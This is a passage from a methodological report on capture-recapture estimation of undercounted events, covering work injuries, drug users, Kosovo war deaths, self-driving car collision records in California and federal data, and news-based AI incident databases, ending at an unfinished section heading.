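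The researchers put much of their work into making the lists comparable. They included only injuries that kept the worker off work long enough to qualify for compensation, which meant more than three days in most of the states and more than seven in New Mexico. They left out industries with different reporting rules, such as mining and railroads. Large employers had to report to the survey only injuries from certain dates, so the researchers dropped unmatched compensation cases from other dates.

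The researchers treated two records as the same injury if eight items agreed, including the worker's name, the employer and the date. This produced 90% to 95% of the matches. A computer program ranked the remaining candidates, and two people decided which were real matches. Some companies had several sites, only some of which were in the survey, but the compensation files usually didn't show where an injury had happened. The researchers therefore assumed that all of a company's sites had the same injury and reporting rates, and estimated how many of its unmatched injuries came from sites outside the survey.

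In Washington, 104,664 injuries were in both the compensation files and the survey, 95,590 were only in the compensation files, and 5,648 were only in the survey. If the two records are independent, about 5,200 injuries were in neither (95,590 × 5,648 / 104,664). Across the six states, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that compensation systems missed over 180,000 injuries, the survey missed almost 340,000, and about 69,000 were in neither.

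They doubted that the records were independent. The same employee may fill in the survey and file the compensation claims. Some employers think an injury that doesn't qualify for compensation doesn't belong in the survey either. And if a worker never tells a supervisor about an injury, it will rarely appear in either record. All of this would raise the odds ratio above 1. Since they couldn't estimate the odds ratio from two lists, they repeated the calculation with values of 3 and 5. The table shows the capture fractions for odds ratios of 1 and 5.

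| State | Compensation, odds ratio 1 / 5 | Survey, odds ratio 1 / 5 | Either record, odds ratio 1 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% / 84% | 55% / 52% | 96% / 86% |
| West Virginia | 91% / 85% | 76% / 71% | 97% / 90% |
| Oregon | 77% / 61% | 56% / 45% | 88% / 68% |
| Wisconsin | 75% / 61% | 65% / 53% | 92% / 74% |
| New Mexico | 67% / 45% | 51% / 37% | 84% / 57% |
| Minnesota | 65% / 52% | 68% / 53% | 87% / 67% |

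The odds ratio multiplies the estimated number of injuries in neither record, so it matters less where that number is small. The compensation files contained 95% of the survey's injuries in Washington but only 66% in New Mexico, where applying the odds ratio lowers the estimated share of injuries in at least one record from 84% to 57%.

Comparisons between states are also unreliable, because dependence between the lists may differ from state to state. The survey seems more complete in Minnesota (68%) than in Oregon (56%). If the odds ratio were 5 in Minnesota and 1 in Oregon, the order would reverse, with 53% in Minnesota and 56% in Oregon.

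The researchers adjusted these figures for the worker's age, sex and time in the job, the type of injury, and the employer's industry and size. The adjustments made little difference, which rules out a large effect from those characteristics but not from others, such as whether a worker feared being punished for filing a claim.

Boden and Ozonoff describe the estimate under independence as a lower bound on the true number of injuries, which is reasonable if the dependence is positive and they found nearly all the matches. Missed matches and errors in the adjustment for companies with several sites would both inflate the estimate. A similar study in Michigan handled those companies differently and found that the survey captured only 32% of injuries, well below the estimate for any of the six states under independence. Boden and Ozonoff couldn't tell whether the difference came from the methods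 or from something particular to Michigan. In a later analysis of California records, Boden again named dependence, the accuracy of matching and differences between the populations as the sources of uncertainty.

Surveys of workers don't establish the odds ratio either. An Oregon survey found that workers reported 61% of injuries to workers' compensation in 2002, which matches the estimate for an odds ratio of 5. But a Washington survey found 52%, far below even the 84% in the table. Both surveys included injuries that caused no lost work time, which workers are probably less likely to report.

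### Problem drug users in England on three lists

The number of people dependent on opioids usually has to be estimated indirectly, because many users won't admit to it in a survey. Researchers therefore use lists from services that drug users encounter, and count people instead of events. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examined records of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine between April 2009 and March 2010. Three of the lists, covering drug treatment, arrests for possession, and probation, together contained 192,551 people.

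| Treatment | Arrest | Probation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,868 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3,123 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 21,633 |
| Yes | No | No | 147,049 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 349 |
| No | Yes | No | 4,491 |
| No | No | Yes | 14,038 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

A third list can make it possible to detect dependence that would be missed with only two. As an illustration, applying the two-list formula to each pair gives estimates of 342,000 people from treatment and arrests, 280,000 from treatment and probation, and 168,000 from arrests and probation. The last estimate is impossible because the lists already contain more than 168,000 people. People who have been arrested are evidently more likely than others to be on probation.

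Analysts usually handle such dependence with a log-linear model. Let T be 1 for people on the treatment list and 0 for others, and define A and P in the same way for arrests and probation. The model for the expected number of people in each row is

log(number) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂A + b₃P + b₄TA + b₅TP + b₆AP + b₇TAP

The terms with two letters allow each pair of lists to be dependent. The last term allows the dependence between two lists to vary with whether a person is on the third. For people on no list, every term except b₀ is zero, so b₀ is the logarithm of the missing number. But the model has eight coefficients and only seven counts to estimate them from, so the analyst has to leave out at least one term.

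The usual choice is to drop the last term, which makes the odds ratio between treatment and arrest the same for people on probation as for everyone else. Among people on probation it is (1,868 × 14,038) / (21,633 × 349), or about 3.47. About 734,500 people must be missing for the odds ratio among the rest to match. If treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation, the missing number is 147,049 × 4,491 / 3,123, or about 211,500.

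Dropping one of the two-list terms gives three alternatives to the usual model. All four fit the seven counts perfectly.

| Assumption | People on no list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
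| Dependence between any two lists is the same whether or not people are on the third | 734,500 | 927,000 |

The usual rule leads to an estimate of 927,000 people. This would be 2.7% of everyone aged 15 to 64 and more than three times the published estimate, and experts considered it infeasible. With a fourth list added, of people in prison, the best-fitting of the 113 standard models gave an even less plausible estimate of 1,614,000.

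### Why referrals break the method

Jones and colleagues point to referrals between services as one likely cause. For example, criminal justice staff send drug users to treatment. Because one service referred these people to the other, their presence on both lists doesn't help estimate how many users neither service has met. The researchers compare this to catching fish in a net, setting some aside, and counting them again in the second catch.

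Suppose there are 800 drug users. List A has 200 of them, list B has 120, and 30 are on both. The formula correctly gives 800. If the service that keeps list A then refers 30 more of its clients to the service that keeps list B, list B grows to 150 and the overlap to 60, and the estimate falls to 500. Databases of AI incidents that copy cases from one another would also make the estimate too low.

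With three lists, referrals can also break the rule about the missing term. If people arrive in treatment from both arrest and probation, those two lists can become dependent among people in treatment while staying independent among everyone else. This is the case in the second row of the table above, where the total is 373,200. But Jones and colleagues don't endorse that figure, because they also expect arrests to lead to probation and people who commit one crime to commit others. They doubt that any of the four models is right.

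The researchers tested the models on two simulated populations of 200,000 people with known referrals. In one, 86,600 people were on no list. The usual model estimated 60,400, while one of its three alternatives came close, with 85,500. In the other, the true number was 57,100, and the four perfectly fitting models estimated 9,700, 38,300, 163,700 and 734,500. A model that treated all the lists as independent had the worst fit but estimated 57,000, because its errors happened to cancel. The researchers could get the right answer on purpose only by including the referrals they had built into the simulation. An analyst of real lists would have to learn about referrals from the services.

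### An attempt to repair the lists in Bristol

Some services record who referred each client. Jones, Welton and colleagues (2015), in *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*, used this information to estimate how many people injected drugs in Bristol in 2011. Their three lists covered treatment, a needle exchange and a criminal justice team. The lists contained 2,450 people, 93% of whom were in treatment. Five models fitted equally well but gave estimates from 2,740 to 6,890.

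Removing people whom the criminal justice team had referred to treatment narrowed the range to between 3,070 and 5,320. The researchers then kept only people who had started treatment that year, because they suspected long-term patients led more settled lives and were less likely to turn up at the other services. With both changes, the estimates from all the models fell between 2,320 and 3,670. The simplest model was now good enough, but its estimate of 2,350 was lower than the number of people the services had seen.

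Accounting for age, sex and unstable housing raised the estimate to 2,690. Housing improved the fit far more than age and sex, which analysts usually have. The researchers then added data on drug-related deaths and required the totals to be at least as large as the number of people seen, which gave a final estimate of 2,770 (95% interval 2,570 to 3,110). That requirement partly explains the lower part of the range, but the example shows that knowing how people get onto the lists can remove much of the disagreement between models.

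### Counting deaths instead of overlaps

Estimates can also use deaths instead of the overlap between lists. In *Multi-Parameter Estimation of Prevalence (MPEP)*, Markoulidakis, Hickman and colleagues (2026) estimate opioid dependence in Scotland from a single list of people, linked to records of what later happened to them. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2014 paper about referrals.

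The list contains everyone aged 15 to 64 who had received opioid agonist therapy, such as methadone, in the current year or the four years before. The researchers calculate the rate at which these people die from opioids while off treatment. They then divide the number of opioid deaths among people not on the list by this rate. In an invented example, people on the list spend a total of 10,000 years off treatment and 200 of them die, a rate of 2% a year. If another 100 people die who were not on the list, about 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 people with opioid dependence must have been missing from it. The actual model estimates separate rates by age, sex, year and region.

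This method doesn't require independent lists. Its main assumption is that people outside the list die at the same rate as similar people on it who are off treatment. If people outside the list died at half that rate, the 100 deaths would imply 10,000 people. The method also assumes that the deaths occur only among people with opioid dependence, that the list includes everyone who received the therapy, and that everyone on it is dependent.

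Each missed match raises the estimate in two ways, by lowering the death rate on the list and by adding a death outside it. If 20 of the 200 deaths on the list fail to match, the rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, the deaths outside the list rise from 100 to 120, and the estimate rises from 5,000 to about 6,700. An earlier version for England matched people only by initials and date of birth, so it included a parameter for the probability of a correct match.

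The researchers can check their estimate by repeating the calculation with another kind of event. For Scotland, they made one estimate from deaths and another from hospital admissions for non-fatal overdoses. The two were close in most years. For 2022/23, they estimated that 1.29% of the population was dependent on opioids using deaths and 1.17% using admissions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). One significant difference in nine years isn't surprising on its own, but the estimate from deaths was higher in eight of the nine.

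Markoulidakis and colleagues suggest that hospital staff may recognise an opioid overdose more easily in someone with a history of treatment. Admissions would then undercount people not on the treatment list. Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, because people who never sought treatment may have a lower risk of both death and overdose, which would make both estimates too low by a similar amount.

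### Hidden differences between cases

The example with severe and mild events was easy to fix because the analyst knew which events were severe. If nobody has recorded the severity, the analyst can try a latent-class model, a mixture model that assumes the lists are independent within each hidden group. For three lists, the probability that a case is on A and B but not on C is

Σ v_j × q_jA × q_jB × (1 − q_jC), over the groups j

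Here v_j is the share of cases in group j, and q_jA is the probability that a case in that group is on list A.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) proves that such a model is guaranteed to determine the missing share only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so two groups need four lists and three groups need six. With four lists and three groups, the model has no more unknowns than the data could in principle determine, but different totals can still fit the data equally well. The paper's counterexample gives every list the same chance of capturing a case within each group, so the model might work with fewer lists if the analyst could rule that out.

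Real populations may not consist of a few uniform groups. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models of how capture probabilities vary can predict almost the same data from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with two models of a study in which biologists set traps five times. In one model the log-odds of capture follow a bell curve, and in the other the probability of capture follows a beta distribution, with more animals that are almost impossible to catch.

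| | Bell curve for log-odds | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Caught twice | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Caught three times | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| Caught four times | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Caught five times | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Never caught, for every 100 caught | 83 | 156 |

Only an enormous sample could distinguish these models. In another of Link's examples, two models make identical predictions for the captured animals, so no sample of any size could distinguish them. Yet for every 100 animals caught, the number never caught is 22 under one model and 15 under the other. Every animal in that example has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, so the problem can occur even when no animal is impossible to catch.

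Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied that the total is identifiable once the analyst chooses a suitable family of distributions. This is true, but the analyst has to base that choice on information from outside the data. Holzmann and Munk later accepted that the approach may be unsatisfactory without such information.

### A lower bound, and when it fails

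Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, considered Link too pessimistic. Although the counts can't provide an upper limit on the number of missing cases, they can provide a lower one. The best-known lower bound is Anne Chao's. If f₁ cases were captured exactly once and f₂ exactly twice in T attempts, then apart from chance

missing cases ≥ ((T − 1) / T) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The proof assumes that each case has its own capture probability p, which is constant across attempts. The expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂ are then proportional to the averages of (1 − p)^T, Tp(1 − p)^(T−1) and ½T(T − 1)p²(1 − p)^(T−2) over all cases. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of a product is at most the product of the averages of the two factors' squares. Applying this to (1 − p)^(T/2) and p(1 − p)^(T/2−1) gives the bound. The two sides are equal when every case has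 the same p, and if p varies, more cases are missing than the bound indicates.

In a real dataset that Mao uses, three capture attempts found 187 cases once, 56 twice and 28 three times. The lower bound on missing cases is (2/3) × 187² / 112, or about 208, in addition to the 271 captured. Mao also fits models with two groups of cases that reproduce all three counts exactly and imply 209, 234, 263 or 297 missing cases. Even a lower bound can be useful. If a city's health department has seen 20,000 people who inject drugs, it helps to know that there are at least 30,000.

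The bound suits repeated trapping better than administrative lists, which often differ greatly in size. Among the English drug users, 165,578 people were on one list and 25,105 were on two. As an illustrative calculation, the formula would give a "minimum" of 364,000 missing people and a total of 557,000, which is higher than the totals from three of the four perfectly fitting models. Most of the people on only one list were in treatment, and the size of the treatment list raises the estimate even though it isn't evidence that many people are hard to find. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues consider equal chances of appearing on each list implausible for human populations in general.

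### Choosing an assumption for Kosovo

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend that analysts state which assumption connects the recorded cases to the missing ones, and justify it using what they know about how the lists were compiled. They demonstrate this with data on civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between March 20 and June 22, 1999. Three organisations had made lists from interviews with refugees, and a fourth list came from exhumations. Together the lists contained 4,400 people.

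The original analysis dropped the highest-order term, as analysts usually do. With four lists, dropping it assumes that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, which is hard to relate to anything the interviewers did. When Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues applied this assumption to the four lists, they estimated 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579.

They preferred to assume that two of the interview lists, those of the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent. The organisations had made no effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses, and they had interviewed people in similar areas. Applying the two-list formula to these two of the four lists gives 1,528 × 685 / 108, or 9,691 deaths (8,074 to 11,308).

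They then asked how wrong the assumption might be. Human Rights Watch chose some regions because of reports of abuses there, so a death on its list may have been more likely to appear on the other list too. An odds ratio of 1.1 between the lists raises the estimate to 10,534, and one of 1.4 raises it to 12,942. The odds ratio would have to be about 2 to reach 16,941, their estimate under the usual assumption, and they doubt that the dependence was that strong.

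They advise against publishing any estimate if no assumption is defensible. Someone doing a sensitivity analysis still has to justify the range of odds ratios, but a range is often easier to defend than exact independence. If historians of the war could establish that the odds ratio was between 1 and 1.4, the number of deaths would be between about 9,700 and 12,900, before allowing for chance.

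## Self-driving car collisions in California, where press and mandatory records can be compared

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report their collisions to the state, whether or not the press covers them. Some of the same collisions also appear in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. Because the state's records are close to a true count, comparing the two sources shows how well press coverage tracks AI incidents in this field.

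### Collisions per mile

Until April 2026, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations required companies to report, within ten days, any collision on a public road that involved a car operating under a testing permit and damaged property or hurt someone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes a dated list of these reports and had received 915 by January 9, 2026 (California DMV, 2026). Companies also had to report each year how many miles their test cars had driven in autonomous mode, so the exposure is known too.

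This table divides the number of collisions on the list by test miles. The calculation is illustrative, and its mileage figures come from CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021), *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* and California DMV (2026).

| Period | Test miles | Collisions on the list | Collisions per million miles |
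|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2018 to Nov 2019 | about 2.8 million | 101 | 36 |
| Dec 2019 to Nov 2020 | nearly 2 million | 47 | 24 |
| Dec 2020 to Nov 2024 | 23.4 million | 490 | 21 |
| Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | over 9 million | 138 | 15 |

The falling rate doesn't prove that the cars became safer, since it would also fall if companies reported a smaller share of their collisions.

The list also includes collisions while a person was driving. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) examined the reports up to June 2019 and kept only the 114 in which the car was driving itself or control was passing between car and driver. The list has 173 entries for that period, so people were driving in about a third of the collisions. The early rates in the table are too high because the mileage covers only autonomous driving.

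### How closely press reports follow the state's list

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the state's list with the AI Incident Database, which contained 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. In the months that both records cover, the database has zero to four incidents a month and the state's list has zero to 22 collisions.

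The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This sounds like strong evidence that press coverage is erratic, but even perfectly steady coverage would give a modest correlation, because chance has a large effect on such small counts. If journalists cover each collision with the same probability p, the expected correlation is

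√( pV / (pV + (1 − p)M) )

where M is the average monthly number of collisions on the state's list and V is its variance. From January 2019 to February 2025, M was about 9 and V about 22. The database has 39 incidents for the four years in which the list has 490 collisions, so p could be around 8%. The formula then gives 0.42. If half of the 39 incidents had nothing to do with the state's list, for example because they happened elsewhere, the expected correlation would be only about 0.22 (both figures are illustrative calculations). With 85 months of data, a measured value of 0.123 has a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.33. So the data count against steady coverage if nearly all the incidents belong on the state's list, but not if half of them don't.

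The comparison may also contain a mistake. The researchers say the overlap runs for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. They also analysed 793 state reports, whereas the list has about 670 for those 74 months and 787 up to the end of 2025. Both the 85 months and the 793 reports would fit a period that ended in January 2026. If the researchers filled in the last 11 months of the press series with zeros, they made the correlation look weaker than it was.

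They also checked whether the press series follows the state's list after a delay. They shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. But the study dates incidents by when they happened, so late news coverage shouldn't have shifted the series much.

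For another test, the researchers assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for each record. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

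κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Much of the disagreement comes from the labels. A month without incidents counts as "no evidenced occurrence". The researchers gave this label to 46 of the 85 months in the press series and to none in the state series, although the state's list has no collisions for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023. Those 46 months could not match. Even a small but steady sample of collisions would have many empty months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

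Finally, a program looked for change points, which are dates when the average level of a series shifts. It found three in the press series and five in the state's, and two of them, February 2021 and November 2024, were in both. All the dates are a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the program seems to have tested only every fifth month, which leaves 16 possible dates in 85 months. Three dates and five dates drawn at random from those 16 would have at least two in common about a fifth of the time, so the two shared dates are weak evidence that the records agree.

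Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless service in October 2023. Collisions on the state's list, across all companies, fell from 88 in the six months before October to 36 in the six months after. The press series rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the same period, which the researchers attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise isn't statistically significant, but an analyst who relied on the press would not have seen that collisions had fallen by more than half.

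The choice of record also changes how the cars compare with human drivers. The press incidents come to 1.67 per million test miles, below the rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles that the researchers mention for ordinary traffic. The state's list gives 21 per million, ten times the human rate. Neither comparison is fair, because the press figure divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California, and the state's list includes minor collisions that nobody would report to the police.

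### Why 8% is not a capture fraction

For December 2020 to November 2024, the database has 39 incidents and the state's list has 490 collisions, a ratio of 8%. For the whole period from 2014 to February 2025, the ratio is 75 to 797, or 9.4%. Yearly ratios for California alone would show whether coverage has been stable, but the study gives only totals for the press incidents and doesn't separate those in California from the rest.

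Some of the 75 incidents clearly don't belong in the comparison. They include crashes in other states and crashes of Tesla cars with driver assistance, for which the state's rule doesn't require a report. At least two weren't collisions. One involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and the other was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Removing such cases would lower the ratio, but removing collisions with a human driver from the state's list would raise it. If a third of the 490 were collisions with a human driver, as in the early years, the ratio would be 12%.

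Measuring the capture fraction would require matching individual incidents to collisions on the state's list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 15 of the 39 incidents match. The press would then have captured 15 of 490 registered collisions, or about 3%.

Even this would be a share of only the registered collisions, and the state's list isn't complete. The best-known self-driving collision in California happened on October 2, 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. It is in the AI Incident Database, but the state's list, which has Cruise collisions dated September 27 and October 6, has none dated October 2.

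### Collisions that never reached the state's list

Permits may explain the missing entry. The ten-day rule covered only cars with a testing permit, so a company with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, did not have to report collisions to the DMV. This became a large gap as robotaxi services grew. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together drove only 23.4 million test miles in the four years to November 2024.

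The briefing says companies sent the DMV crash data from deployed cars anyway, but the public list can't contain all of it. Companies have reported 1,352 California crashes to the federal government since mid-2021, while the state's list has 596 from July 2021 to the end of 2025. The federal total covers about five more months, which might account for 250 crashes. Without those, the federal records would still have nearly twice as many crashes, even though the state's list also includes collisions that happened while a human was driving.

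The DMV also had no records of driverless cars that stopped in traffic and couldn't continue. According to the briefing, it knew of these cases only from social media and news reports. San Francisco's transportation authority collected emergency calls about them, but thought the calls covered only a fraction, since most came late at night, when few people were around to notice.

New rules described in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) took effect on April 28, 2026. They extend collision reporting to deployed cars and replace the ten-day deadline with a five-day deadline for serious crashes and monthly reports for others. Companies must also report miles for deployed cars and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck. These changes close the largest gaps, but they also make counts from before and after the change hard to compare. The new rules alone could explain a jump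 in the state's 2026 count.

### The federal list and its 2025 changes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, has collected crash reports since 2021 from companies named in an order it issued. The order covers self-driving systems as well as driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough to meet the order's threshold.

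NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the requirements starting June 16, 2025. The table shows the main changes, with the earlier rules taken from Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* and *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023).

| | Before | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital, or is hit while walking or cycling | Report within one day, update on day ten | Report within five days, update if there is news |
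| Driver-assistance crash in which a car needs towing, but with no injury or airbag deployment | Report | No report |
| Self-driving car in a crash with only minor damage | Report | Report only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle |
| Several companies have a duty to report the same crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |

Companies no longer have to tell NHTSA when another driver lightly bumps one of their self-driving cars from behind. The Assembly's briefing cites research finding that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, so this exception may remove many reports.

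Companies have to report only the crashes they know about. Self-driving cars usually send their maker detailed data, but many cars with driver assistance don't. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and that the data may not represent all crashes. A manufacturer whose cars send more data can therefore look more dangerous than one whose cars send little. The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the counts alone can't show which system is riskier, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

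### Cruise's incomplete report and Tesla's late ones

Companies that fail to report to NHTSA on time, fully and truthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Two cases show that reports can still be flawed.

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after allegations that the company had paused the video before the dragging began. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and that November it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine to settle a federal charge of filing a false report. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors has since ended the robotaxi service.

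This crash was in the federal data from the start, so a count of crashes would have included it. But a search for cases in which a self-driving car dragged a person would have found none, because the company reported the crash but hid the dragging.

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. The rules at the time mostly gave Tesla one or five days to report a crash after learning of it. Many of the late reports arrived in a single batch, and others arrived gradually (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

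NHTSA sent Tesla questions in the autumn, and Tesla's initial response came with its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated November 21. That appears to be the latest public step, with no published finding or penalty so far. Until the late reports arrived, nobody outside Tesla could tell a delayed report from a crash that Tesla would never report. Methods that correct for reporting delays would also work poorly here, because they estimate the delay from past reports, and a fault in one company's data collection can suddenly change it. The inquiry started from reports that eventually came in, so those reports alone can't show how many crashes are still missing.

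### Two duties for the same company

California's list and the federal one look well suited to capture-recapture, but nobody appears to have matched them to estimate how many crashes are missing from both. Researchers have mostly used each list to supplement the other. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* took 1,001 driver-assistance crashes from the federal data and 548 self-driving crashes from the state's. *AVOID* (2023) built a larger dataset by adding news reports and social media posts to both lists.

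*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used two sets of records to estimate how many crashes occurred during Cruise's driverless pilot in San Francisco. Cruise had separate permits for the pilot and for commercial deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission received crash data only for deployment. The paper subtracted the commission's count from the number of Cruise's driverless crashes in San Francisco in the federal data, and treated the remainder as pilot crashes. This works only if both sets of records are complete. If ten deployment crashes were missing from the federal data but not from the commission's, the estimate for the pilot would be ten too low.

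Matching reports would take some work because NHTSA publishes the month of each crash but not the day, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. A researcher would often have to rely on the written descriptions to decide whether two reports concern the same crash.

Even if every record were matched correctly, the total wouldn't be reliable, because the same company files both reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's cars have 100 crashes and the company learns of 80. It reports 90% of these to the state and, independently, 90% to NHTSA. Each list has 72 crashes, with about 65 on both, and the two-list formula gives 72 × 72 / 65, or about 80. This estimate includes the crashes the company forgot to file, but not the 20 it never learned of. It would also miss any crash the company hid from both agencies.

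The 2026 rules make the lists even more alike because California now asks for collision reports in line with the federal order, so a company can send both agencies the same report. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the state and federal duties overlap.

The press isn't fully independent of the federal list either. Under NHTSA's order, a media report of a crash counts as notice to the company, which must then report the crash even if it hasn't verified the facts. Crashes in the news are therefore more likely to be on the federal list, so matching the AI Incident Database with the federal data would underestimate the total.

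An independent list would need information from someone other than the company or the press, such as the police. Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. But the officer gives the notice to the company, which has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV.

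## Public databases of AI incidents built from news reports

Few kinds of AI harm have a mandatory register like California's, so researchers counting them usually rely on databases built from news reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three that researchers commonly cite: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The three list similar events, but they are not ideal for capture-recapture because they mostly contain incidents that journalists have already noticed.

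### How each database finds its incidents

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database news articles, and occasionally court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Editors then decide which of them describe an incident, defined as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors don't verify every allegation, and they group all reports on the same incident under one number. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read an article. The database held 1,460 incidents at the time, around May 2026. Its incident numbers have since reached 1782, which is a data theft from South Korean financial institutions that made the news in late October.

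AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Anyone can submit an entry to either database, and both review submissions before publishing them, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AIAAIC also accepts controversies, and its subjects include job losses and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in AIAAIC in September 2024, and the repository is probably larger now. AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes harms that stay secret.

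The OECD monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated news. Between 10 and 30 a day are classified as incidents or hazards (the OECD gives both figures). Another model compares each one with the ten most similar entries and determines whether to merge them.

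In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. A few months earlier, Mengesha and colleagues had counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there, so more than a third of the entries at that time were hazards.

### Nine thousand incidents and no count of the overlap

*Whose Risks Count?* pooled the three databases' records from January 2016 to early September 2026. The researchers first removed OECD entries that reported no actual harm. They then matched records that shared an article link or an AIID number. They used a language model to check whether other records with similar summaries and dates within 45 days of each other described the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

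A two-list estimate needs the number of incidents that appear on both lists. The researchers merged each OECD record that duplicated an AIID or AIAAIC incident into that incident, so the 6,129 are incidents that only the OECD monitor had. The paper and its appendix explain the merging rules but don't give the number of incidents that were in more than one database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't give this number either. It credits each of its 1,331 child-related incidents to a single database: 1,143 to the OECD monitor, 141 to AIAAIC and 47 to the AIID.

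AIAAIC's current size would be enough to calculate its overlap with the AIID. Judging by its numbering, the AIID supplied about 1,600 of the 2,872 incidents, which leaves 1,272 that only AIAAIC had. If AIAAIC had 1,672 in all, for example, 400 would be in both. The table applies the two-list formula to three invented overlaps, so its results are only illustrative.

| Incidents in both databases | Total, odds ratio 1 | Total, odds ratio 5 | Total, odds ratio 100 |
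|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11,800 | 47,400 | 893,000 |
| 400 | 6,700 | 22,000 | 384,000 |
| 800 | 4,100 | 9,200 | 130,000 |

An odds ratio of 100 is plausible here, although Boden and Ozonoff used none higher than 5 for work injuries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 incidents happen and journalists cover 500 of them. Each database independently finds 60% of the covered incidents, so each has 300, with 180 in common. The two-list formula gives 300 × 300 / 180 = 500. This estimate includes the 80 covered incidents that both databases missed, but leaves out the 9,500 that no journalist covered. Among all 10,000 incidents, the odds ratio is about 120.

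### Shared sources

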